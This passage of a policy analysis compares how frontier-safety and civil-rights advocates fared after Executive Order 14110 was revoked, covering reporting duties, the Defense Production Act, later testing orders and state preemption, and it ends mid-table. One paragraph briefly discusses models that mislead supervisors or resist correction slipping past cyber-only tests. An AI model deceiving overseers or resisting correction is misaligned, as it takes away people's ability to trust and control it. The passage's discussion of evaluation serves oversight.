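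Her argument is most useful as a warning that looking only for repealed rules misses much of what the government now does to AI companies, including actions that affect frontier safety. It leaves open whether those actions serve the purposes that either group had in mind.

### The only direct duty on developers

The argument that frontier safety lost more begins with the reporting duty, which had legal force. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), a hostile critique written two months before the revocation, found almost no regulation in the order "save a modest reporting requirement" on companies training the largest models.

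O'Brien and Parvini (2025) wrote in the Associated Press report *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* that agencies had largely finished studying AI's effects on workplaces, education, public benefits and cybersecurity. They described the developers' duty to share details of their most powerful systems before release as the "one major piece that remained". That duty to keep reporting on future models could not outlast the order the way the finished studies could.

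Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, also put the reporting duty first. In *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, the group's statement on the day of the repeal, MacKenzie wrote that the short-term effect was to end compulsory sharing of safety-test results. Neither he nor O'Brien and Parvini said that civil-rights advocates had lost less, and O'Brien and Parvini went on to warn that Trump's new actions threatened Biden's efforts to curb discriminatory AI in government.

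The comparison is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. Civil-rights advocates could still rely on anti-discrimination statutes after January 2025, and agencies kept some of the safeguards on their own high-impact AI. Frontier-safety advocates had no federal statute that made developers report to the government, so the revocation left them with voluntary cooperation. Discussing staff cuts at the AI Safety Institute, a former senior Commerce official told Axios in February 2025 that losing visibility into the most powerful models would be dangerous later, even if it made little difference immediately. The end of the reporting duty raised the same concern.

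The institute's survival weakens this argument less than it first seems to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* explains that the Commerce Department announced the institute a day after Biden signed the order but set it up under powers the department already had. The revocation therefore could not abolish it. The institute also had unusually wide support, with more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, asking Congress to write it into law. Its survival shows that frontier testing had powerful supporters, but not that any part of section 4.2 survived.

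The same explainer gives two reasons to doubt the greater-loss view. The Biden administration never finalised the rule it proposed in September 2024, so the permanent version of the reporting duty did not exist when Trump took office. And in January 2025 the group thought the OMB guidance on government AI was in more danger than the institute, because the Trump administration disliked its language about "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. If that forecast had been right, the case that frontier safety lost more would be much weaker, but OMB kept a good part of the safeguards attached to those two categories when it dropped them.

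Whether frontier safety lost more also depends on whether loss is measured by share or by total harm. Frontier-safety advocates lost most of the compulsory power they had gained from the order, but they had not gained much. Civil-rights advocates had made more gains, and the administration went on to attack protections that predated the order. The claim that frontier safety lost more is therefore persuasive about the share of the order's binding requirements that disappeared, but much less so about the total harm to people.

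### Whether security testing counts as safety

By mid-2026 the government was again arranging to examine powerful models before release, which might seem to restore what frontier-safety advocates had lost. Goldman found that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed when it took office. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further than Biden's order had, saying that new models should go through a process and be released once "proven safe", like a drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration.

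The order Trump signed in June 2026 was narrower than Hassett's comparison implied. It set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models, and a classified test to decide which models to include. That test measures advanced cyber capabilities, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at misleading its supervisors could therefore fall outside the framework.

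Cyber capability and deception require different tests. To measure hacking ability, a tester gives the model a target and sees whether it can break in. Testing for deception means giving the model an opportunity to mislead and comparing what it does with what it reports, preferably in a setting it does not recognize as a test. To judge the risk of losing control, testers also need to know whether a model would resist correction or act beyond its instructions. Hacking scores do not measure these behaviors, since a perfectly obedient model could score very high and an untrustworthy one could score low.

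Of the dangerous capabilities that Biden's order gave as examples, the June 2026 test covers cyberattacks, and the revived consortium group covers chemical and biological weapons. Neither clearly covers escaping human control through deception. That capability is also missing from the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed in March for CAISI, the renamed institute: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. These are headings on a slide, not a full list of tests, and CAISI's staff may study deception as part of secure deployment, but the government has not named it as a priority.

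Testing a model also reveals little about the company that made it. In *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, published in Manufacturing Business Technology, a university professor argues that government and industry need to agree on what developers must disclose, such as their training data and methods, their red-teaming practices, and any thefts of models. Section 4.2 had called for some of this information, on planned training, red-team results and the protection of model weights. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on machine-learning security, told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, where only the vendors can manage them, and he worried about leaving vendors to police themselves.

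The new testing should be compared with the old duty as it actually existed. The interim duty covered only tests that companies had chosen to run, and the item on its list closest to loss of control was self-replication. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Government tests can find things that a developer missed or would rather not mention.

The professor writing in Manufacturing Business Technology gives the June order some credit for this reason, finds it striking that the administration acknowledged serious potential for harm, and thinks its use of several overlapping protections reflects expert opinion. CSIS calls the June order a tentative step in the right direction but doubts that it will change what developers already do. These assessments support the middle position that cyber testing is real safety work on one important danger, but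 does not replace the information about companies that section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 demanded or the attention to human control in that order's definition of a dangerous model.

### The power to delay a release

The main objection to the view that frontier safety lost more is that the lost power was weak and the government has since acquired a stronger one. Under section 4.2, officials could read a company's report but could not hold back its model. If officials can now get a developer to delay a release, they have more control over frontier AI than Biden's officials did.

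The June order rules out reading its terms as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement". But companies may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that buys their products and controls their exports. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already dismissed the "fiction of 'voluntarism'" in comments reported in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He warned that the open-ended order could give officials control over much more than model security. Senator Bernie Sanders considered the order voluntary and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

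Thierer was worried about state power, not arguing that frontier-safety advocates had won. His point counts against the greater-loss view only if officials would use their influence for the safety purposes those advocates care about. A delay that lets banks patch their software against a new hacking tool is valuable, but it does not give anyone a reason to check whether the model deceives its users.

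Secrecy makes the power harder to judge. Outside researchers cannot tell whether a classified test is a good one, or why one model passed and another did not. The reports under section 4.2 would also have gone to officials and not to the public. But the old system's computing thresholds and list of required information were public, so developers knew in advance when the duty applied, and anyone could comment on the proposed rule.

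Critics also expect the newer power to be arbitrary. CSIS notes that the June order gives the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a say in which models the framework covers, which suggests political judgement may count for more than technical expertise. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, feared that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Axios reported that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was still working out its order, which then gave the centre no role. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that policy could change quickly again if the president's views did.

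The objection is right that the government became more powerful, but it is weaker on what frontier-safety advocates gained. They had wanted predictable access to information about a wide range of dangers, and they got influence that officials can use or ignore case by case. Some may still prefer a government that has shown it can stop a release, since a later administration could use the same powers to address deception or loss of control. The June framework offers them little security, because a president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

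## The administration's case for repeal

The Republican Party (2024) promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, six months before Trump took office. The platform called the order "dangerous" because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Officials repeated both charges in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the fact sheet for Order 14179. They accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" but did not say which requirements were too burdensome. Vice President Vance took up the same themes in Paris that February. According to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), his four priorities were to make American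 AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias, and help workers.

Republican members of Congress and free-market think tanks also argued that Biden had no legal authority to demand reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, an argument that appears in neither the platform nor the fact sheet. The arguments about burden and legal authority mainly concern the frontier reporting duty, while the charge of political bias concerns the civil-rights provisions.

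### The burden on developers

The investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, worried in 2024 that the United States would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, argued at a hearing she chaired that March that making developers share data about their most valuable assets could scare off newcomers or drive them abroad (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told her the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

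Some critics also thought the order would favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Vance suggested in Paris that dominant companies may ask for safety rules to protect their position. Neil Chilson's *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cited an open letter from technologists, academics and investors who saw the order as a threat to open-source software, which anyone may reuse and modify. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, worked for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies.

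The Commerce Department's figures don't support either complaint very well. In its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which divided among 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, or about half a year of one employee's time. An agency has some reason to underestimate the burden of its own rule, but even several times as many hours would be small for a company that could afford a training run large enough to exceed the thresholds.

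Under the proposed rule, a company would have emailed Commerce each quarter about any training run or computing cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Smaller developers would have had nothing to report, so the direct burden would have fallen on the firms the order supposedly favoured.

Critics had a stronger argument about the future. The Commerce Department expected more companies to exceed the thresholds, and a start-up that did so would have fewer compliance staff than Google. The department was supposed to update the thresholds, and it had already proposed raising the minimum networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so that fewer would be covered. But nothing guaranteed that later updates would keep up with advances in technology.

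Some opponents exaggerated what the duty involved. Mace said companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", although the proposed rule called for quarterly notices. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, feared "a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios (2023). Khan was right, since section 4.2 gave officials no power to refuse permission. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that David Sacks defended Trump's own testing order in a similar way in June 2026, answering people who feared an "FDA for AI".

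The security objection is harder to dismiss. Mace quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the government's records could become a "target list" for foreign spies and hackers. She added that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. Commerce promised to keep companies' reports confidential and asked for advice on storing them, but a legal promise would not protect them from hackers. The risk of theft is a good reason to collect less information or protect it better. It would justify repeal only if the government could not keep the reports reasonably safe or had little use for them.

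Even some supporters of the new administration struggled to say what harm the order had done. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale, told the Associated Press that the order was too long, but he would not name a harmful provision. He said his side strongly agreed with parts of it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Defense Production Act has three parts in force. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to demand information under section 705. Biden's order cited the Act without naming a section, but Chilson guessed that section 705 was the relevant one,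 and the Commerce Department later relied on that section.

Chilson objected mainly that Biden had used the power for the wrong purpose. Officials most often use section 705 to find out whether American industry can meet national defence needs and where to pay for more capacity. Biden used it to ask companies that might have no government contracts about the dangers of their commercial products, even though there was no shortage of AI to fix. The attorneys general of 20 states made the same complaint to the Commerce Secretary in February 2024, writing that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

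Commerce based its defence on the breadth of the statute. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person" when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, expressly including for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support national defence. Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already relied on AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know who was building these models and whether it should encourage more production, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

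All of that fits fairly easily within an industrial survey. The department had more trouble justifying its demand for red-team results on biological weapons. It argued that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who misuse these models, and that the results would show whether the industry needed more investment. The connection is plausible but indirect, since a model's ability to help a terrorist reveals little about whether the armed forces can buy enough AI. A court sympathetic to Chilson might have upheld the questions about production and security but rejected some of those about misuse.

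His objection that the Act is an emergency power is weaker. The text of section 705 that Commerce quoted does not require an emergency, and neither does the more coercive Title I, which depends on the president's judgement about national defence and on findings that a material is scarce and critical. The House bill that the Congressional Research Service analysed would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which would be unnecessary if the Act already had that limit.

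Chilson also argued that Biden could not use the Act to move ahead of Congress while it was considering AI bills. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat at Mace's hearing, replied that the sitting Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that the president had a duty to act on an urgent subject. Connolly's reply was a reasonable political defence, but a president does not gain new legal powers when Congress fails to act. Biden's legal case depended on whether Congress had already given the president this power in the 1950 Act, and no court decided that question before the revocation.

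In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), the lawyers Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues considered the Act one of the most promising existing sources of authority, but thought that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Republican Senator Mike Rounds accepted that Biden had good intentions but said, "we'd like to do this with legislation".

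The administration has since been willing to read the Act broadly. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, whose power to compel contracts goes far beyond a demand for reports. He noted that Republicans had called even the reports "overreach". Biden's precedent would also have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. In 2024 Mace's Republican witnesses had warned that presidents would stretch the Act further, as a Republican administration was now threatening to do.

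The administration can fairly be criticised for inconsistency, but that does not make the original legal objection wrong. The Cato Institute has been more consistent. Its researcher Jennifer Huddleston opposed Biden's use of the Act at the hearing, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for using it as a general tool of economic intervention.

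The legal objection also applies to very little of the order. Chilson told Congress that an order about the government's own use of AI would have been on "solid legal ground", citing the section on AI in criminal justice as an example. If Trump had objected only to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, he could have revoked the reporting requirement and kept the civil-rights directives and the OMB safeguards.

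### Political views in AI models

The administration argued that the equity provisions pressured developers to build political opinions into their systems. In Order 14179, Trump said that AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". But no directive in section 7 of Order 14110 specified what a chatbot should say, so any pressure would have had to be indirect.

Chilson gave the clearest account of how guidance can create that kind of pressure, although he was not writing specifically about political bias. He explained that the Federal Trade Commission often refers to established best practices when it decides whether a company's data security was unfair, so ignoring non-binding advice can later count against a company. Courts could also use NIST's testing standards to decide whether a developer had been negligent. Thierer told Mace he was concerned that officials who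 held companies' test data might informally pressure them behind the scenes to restrict speech.

The order gave some basis for the worry that a cautious developer might train its model to avoid anything officials could call discriminatory, because its definition of red-teaming included a search for "discriminatory outputs". But neither the platform nor the fact sheet included an example of a developer who had changed a model's politics because of the order. Sacks's usual example was Google's image generator, which Fortune (2025) dates to February 2024, less than four months after Biden signed the order. The order did not require Google to design the generator the way it did.

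The critics' main reply is that section 7 mostly concerned tools such as the software landlords use to screen tenants. Such a tool does not express an opinion when it rejects an applicant. Checking whether it wrongly rejects more Black applicants tests how well it works and whether it is lawful. Some conservatives would answer that deciding which disparities to correct is itself a political choice. That is a serious disagreement about what fairness requires, but it does not show that the order put left-wing opinions into chatbots.

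Trump later put more direct pressure on what language models produce. In July 2025 he told agencies to buy only models that met standards of "truth-seeking and ideological neutrality", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The government may choose what it buys, but this policy makes it harder to object in principle to officials influencing AI content.

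Some commentators extended the charge of political bias to safety work. An opinion article in The Blaze urged Trump to ban the order's equity, climate, "algorithmic justice" and "AI safety" goals to prevent new tools of censorship. But Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted in Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* that the administration would keep the AI Safety Institute and move it towards "more concrete definitions of harm" and away from diversity.

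### The laws already in force

Mace told the hearing that AI was already subject to "a plethora of laws", including those against discrimination. On this view, a lender who rejects someone because of race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision, and withdrawing guidance that only explained those laws took away nobody's rights.

This is a largely correct description of the order's legal effect. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, overstated the effect when she told Roll Call that "these protections disappear" with the order. In the same report, the lawyer Gerry Stegmaier said that companies would still face legal consequences for decisions they made with AI, and he expected states to step up enforcement.

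The argument that existing laws can substitute for guidance only works if the government keeps enforcing those laws. Supporters of repeal cannot easily make that argument when Trump has told agencies to stop using disparate impact.

It is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that guidance put heavy pressure on companies. If guidance changed how developers built their products, withdrawing it probably removed some protection as well. A supporter could answer that the guidance demanded more than the law required, and so raised costs without giving anyone a right. The administration would need to identify those excessive demands to make that case, and it did not do so in the platform or the fact sheet.

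The appeal to existing law gives frontier-safety advocates no reassurance at all, because they had no statute of their own to fall back on.

### The AI Action Plan

*Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's July AI Action Plan, was the administration's first full alternative. It presented "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national-security necessity. The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommended that the government contract only with developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", as Fortune reported.

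NIST published the risk framework, a voluntary guide, in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed Order 14110, so removing words from it reached beyond the order that Trump had revoked. The removal changed the government's advice about which harms to look for but did not relieve any company of a legal duty. The instruction named diversity programmes rather than discrimination, so NIST could still advise companies to test for unlawful bias. However, civil-rights advocates got no new protection to replace what they had lost.

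Frontier-safety advocates got more from the plan. Its passages on understanding and controlling models, which the Federation of American Scientists welcomed, addressed some of their main concerns. But the administration did not restore the reporting duty, so the advocates gained research and government attention without any power to make companies disclose what they knew.

### Order 14365 and state laws

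The administration next tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

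Supporters of overriding state AI laws say that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the group assumes would follow. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more persuasively in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that conflicting rules may cost small businesses most and that some could withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

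Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an executive order cannot cancel a statute, but lawsuits and the loss of funding can pressure a state. Colorado replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version, which relies mainly on notice, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests that the lawsuits had some influence, though Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons.

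In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC responded that the commission had no authority to do this.

Order 14365 more obviously targeted civil-rights advocates, because Trump used Colorado's law as his example, but its task force can also challenge state frontier-safety laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad federal limits on state laws.

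Republicans had complained that Biden acted while Congress was still considering AI bills, but Trump signed Order 14365 after the Senate had rejected a moratorium almost unanimously. His action is partly defensible, since a president may direct the government's own lawyers and the task force still has to persuade a court. Even so, the order is in tension with the earlier Republican argument that AI policy should come from Congress.

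### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Its framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Because the framework leaves out algorithmic discrimination, civil-rights advocates could lose state protections without getting federal ones. Frontier-safety advocates could gain or lose, depending on how much the national standard required of developers and whether states could go further.

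Congress has been considering a narrower approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. States could still regulate companies that use AI, such as employers and lenders, so the bill threatens state civil-rights protections less than the administration's approach does.

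In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws on developers stand as well. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, so the next Congress is unlikely to adopt the White House framework as written.

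## How much of the order was binding when it was revoked

Agencies had done almost everything Biden asked of them, according to the White House. Its fact sheet of 29 January 2024, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, reported that they had finished every task due within 90 days. On the order's first anniversary, the White House said they had completed more than 100 actions, all on schedule.

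These counts are a poor guide to legal force, because an agency completed an action by doing whatever the order had assigned, however modest. Nine agencies completed theirs by submitting assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. The Commerce Department completed another by proposing a rule for cloud companies, but the proposal did not yet require them to do anything. How much was lost depends on who had a binding legal duty on 19 January 2025, the day before Trump revoked the order.

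### What companies reported in 2024

Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from developers, so developers did not have to report until she required it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence industries, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register, the survey went to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models.

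BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, using powers that a 2012 executive order had delegated to Commerce. Anyone who wilfully defies a demand under that section risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but the prison term might deter its executives.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview carried by The Independent that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could help officials judge whether systems were safe, but it gave them no way to stop the release of one they considered unsafe.

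Companies responded to the reporting duty. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) says that developers reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they had. It does not name the companies or describe the results. Section 705 forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the reports were. By the time of the announcement, the AI Safety Institute was also testing new models before release under voluntary agreements with two leading developers, and the government may have received some of the same information that way.

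Few finished models can have been large enough to trigger the reporting duty. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Officials probably learned more from the survey about plans and hardware than about existing models above the threshold, and Commerce did not explain which models the test results concerned. Trump ended the duty at about the time it would have begun to cover many finished models, which supports the argument that frontier-safety advocates lost a great deal.

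It is unclear how far the duty continued after the first survey, which weakens that argument. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the survey as requiring companies to report each time they trained a new large language model. But BIS later proposed that companies which had completed the survey should report any changes since then, which suggests that it had no regular system for collecting updates. BIS could have sent another survey at any time, but on 19 January 2025 no regulation set a date for the next report.

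### The quarterly reporting rule

BIS published its proposal for a permanent system on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The rule would have made companies come forward themselves, whereas under the survey officials had to work out which companies to ask. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company included universities and research centres, although BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first.

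The quarterly notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS's follow-up questions would have covered the same training work, model weights and red-team results as section 4.2, along with anything else bearing on a model's safety and reliability or on national security. A company would have had 30 days to give its first answers, 14 days to correct an incomplete one and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The proposal also allowed BIS to ask about other subjects, and critics who feared that a small reporting duty would grow could reasonably point to that open-ended power, even though the estimated burden was light.

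BIS kept the order's main threshold for models but narrowed the test for computing clusters. It tripled the minimum networking speed and specified that companies should measure computing speed "without sparsity". Sparsity lets chips skip some calculations involving zeros, and manufacturers often quote a higher speed that assumes it. Excluding it means fewer clusters reach the computing-speed threshold.

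BIS left the lower threshold for biological models out of the rule because it planned to cover those models in a separate survey. A developer that used 10²⁴ operations to train a model on genetic sequences would have met the order's interim test but would not have had to send a quarterly notice. For advocates worried about biological weapons, this was a gap unless BIS conducted the separate survey.

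The rule also simplified the first step by requiring a company to send a notice about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever the model could do. Questions about dangerous capabilities followed the notice.

### A model just over the threshold

Suppose a developer plans a model with one trillion parameters and trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that language models process. A standard estimate allows six operations per parameter for each token. Running the model on a token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is:

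6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is 20% above the threshold. The developer could have stayed below it by training the same model on fewer than about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The result depends on how one counts operations. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which BIS specified counts as two operations, following industry practice. If it counted as one, the run would total only 6 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer would have had nothing to report. The estimate also assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them, and if this one used a tenth, its total would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁵.

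Before the revocation, a developer with this plan that received the survey had to describe the training and its security, say who would hold the weights, and report the results of any relevant red-team tests it had run. The obligations of a developer that BIS had overlooked were less certain, because the survey was how Commerce turned the president's instruction into a demand on a particular company.

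The proposed rule would have removed that uncertainty. If it had taken effect by April 2025 and the developer planned to start training on 1 September, the developer would have had to report the run in the notice due on 15 April, which covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, three months before training began. Officials would have learned early about the project and its security, but they could have received the finished model's test results only by sending a later round of questions. If the developer never trained anything so large again, it would have had to keep confirming that in short emails for most of the next two years.

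The duty to report a cluster was separate from the duty to report a model. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for computing speed would finish this run in about two weeks at its theoretical maximum, or five weeks at a more realistic 40% of it. A cluster a quarter as fast could do the same work in about 20 weeks at 40%, and the developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

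### The cloud-provider rule

Foreign developers can train models on American computers by renting them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (29 January 2024), would have required providers of rented computing to tell Commerce when they knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. At a minimum, the report would have identified the customer and disclosed the training run.

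American providers would also have had to collect such reports from foreign companies that resold their services, and to stop supplying resellers that refused. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition might cover every sufficiently large model, because Commerce had put off setting the technical limits. Providers therefore could not tell how many customers they would have to report.

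Only part of the proposal came from Biden's order. The rest came from an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, near the end of his first term, which told Commerce to make cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers. When Commerce consulted on that idea in 2021, some respondents doubted it would work, because skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks. Trump left his own order in place when he revoked Biden's, so only the reports on AI training lost their basis in a presidential order.

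Cloud providers had no new duties under the order when it was revoked in January 2025. Commerce had proposed rules for them, but Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* explained at the time that the proposal imposed no immediate obligations on industry.

### Neither rule became final

Both rules appeared close to completion when Biden left office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), published three weeks before the revocation, listed them at the final-rule stage. On his first day, Trump also ordered a freeze on new regulations. Americans for Responsible Innovation said this paused both rules until his officials had reviewed them.

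In September 2025, nearly eight months after Trump revoked the order, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the reporting rule at the final-rule stage, but did not list the cloud rule. The listing is weak evidence that work on the reporting rule continued, because agencies can carry old entries from one agenda to the next without working on them.

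*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a later summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists neither rule among the trade-related rules that Commerce was planning, had completed or had withdrawn. The summary is selective, so the omission does not prove that Commerce formally withdrew the two rules.

Finishing the reporting rule would have given frontier-safety advocates more protection. BIS cited the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation, as well as Biden's order, as authority for the rule, so a final version would have remained in force after 20 January. Commerce would normally have had to propose its repeal and take comments. Congress could still have overturned it, since it can reject regulations from the last months of an outgoing administration by simple majority, and Republicans controlled both houses. But either route would have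 required someone to decide openly to end the reporting duty and defend that choice. Instead, one line in a list of 78 revoked documents removed the order's instruction to require reporting.

### The government's own systems

Federal agencies were under firmer obligations than the companies. OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, gave agencies until 1 December to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety. After that date an agency had to stop using any system that did not meet them, unless it had an extension or waiver. This requirement had been in force for seven weeks when Trump revoked the order.

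OMB could extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year. An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard by explaining in writing why applying it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and had to report the waiver to OMB. These exceptions make compliance difficult to measure. Agencies listed 351 uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many had the required safeguards. The Department of Homeland Security reported in December that it had brought most of its covered systems in operation into compliance and had obtained extensions for others. OMB relied largely on the agencies' own reports.

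The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, had hardly begun to apply. Most of its requirements covered contracts that agencies advertised from 23 March 2025, one day before Trump's deadline for OMB to revise both memoranda. Many vendors therefore had no new contract under its terms before the revision was due.

The revocation did not cancel either memorandum. OMB had issued M-24-10 partly under the 2020 law on AI in government, which Trump signed, so it still had a statutory reason to give agencies some instructions. The safeguards continued to bind agencies until OMB revised them, but officials knew the revision was coming and had less reason to spend money on compliance.

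Nobody could fine an agency for ignoring M-24-10 or sue under it, though OMB could press the agency through supervision and the budget process.

### The civil-rights documents

The departments with firm instructions in section 7 had published their main documents by January 2025. None of those documents created new legal duties for private companies.

| Department | What it published | Legal force |
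|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Plan for automated systems in state and local benefits, April 2024 | Recommendations; existing programme rules still applied |
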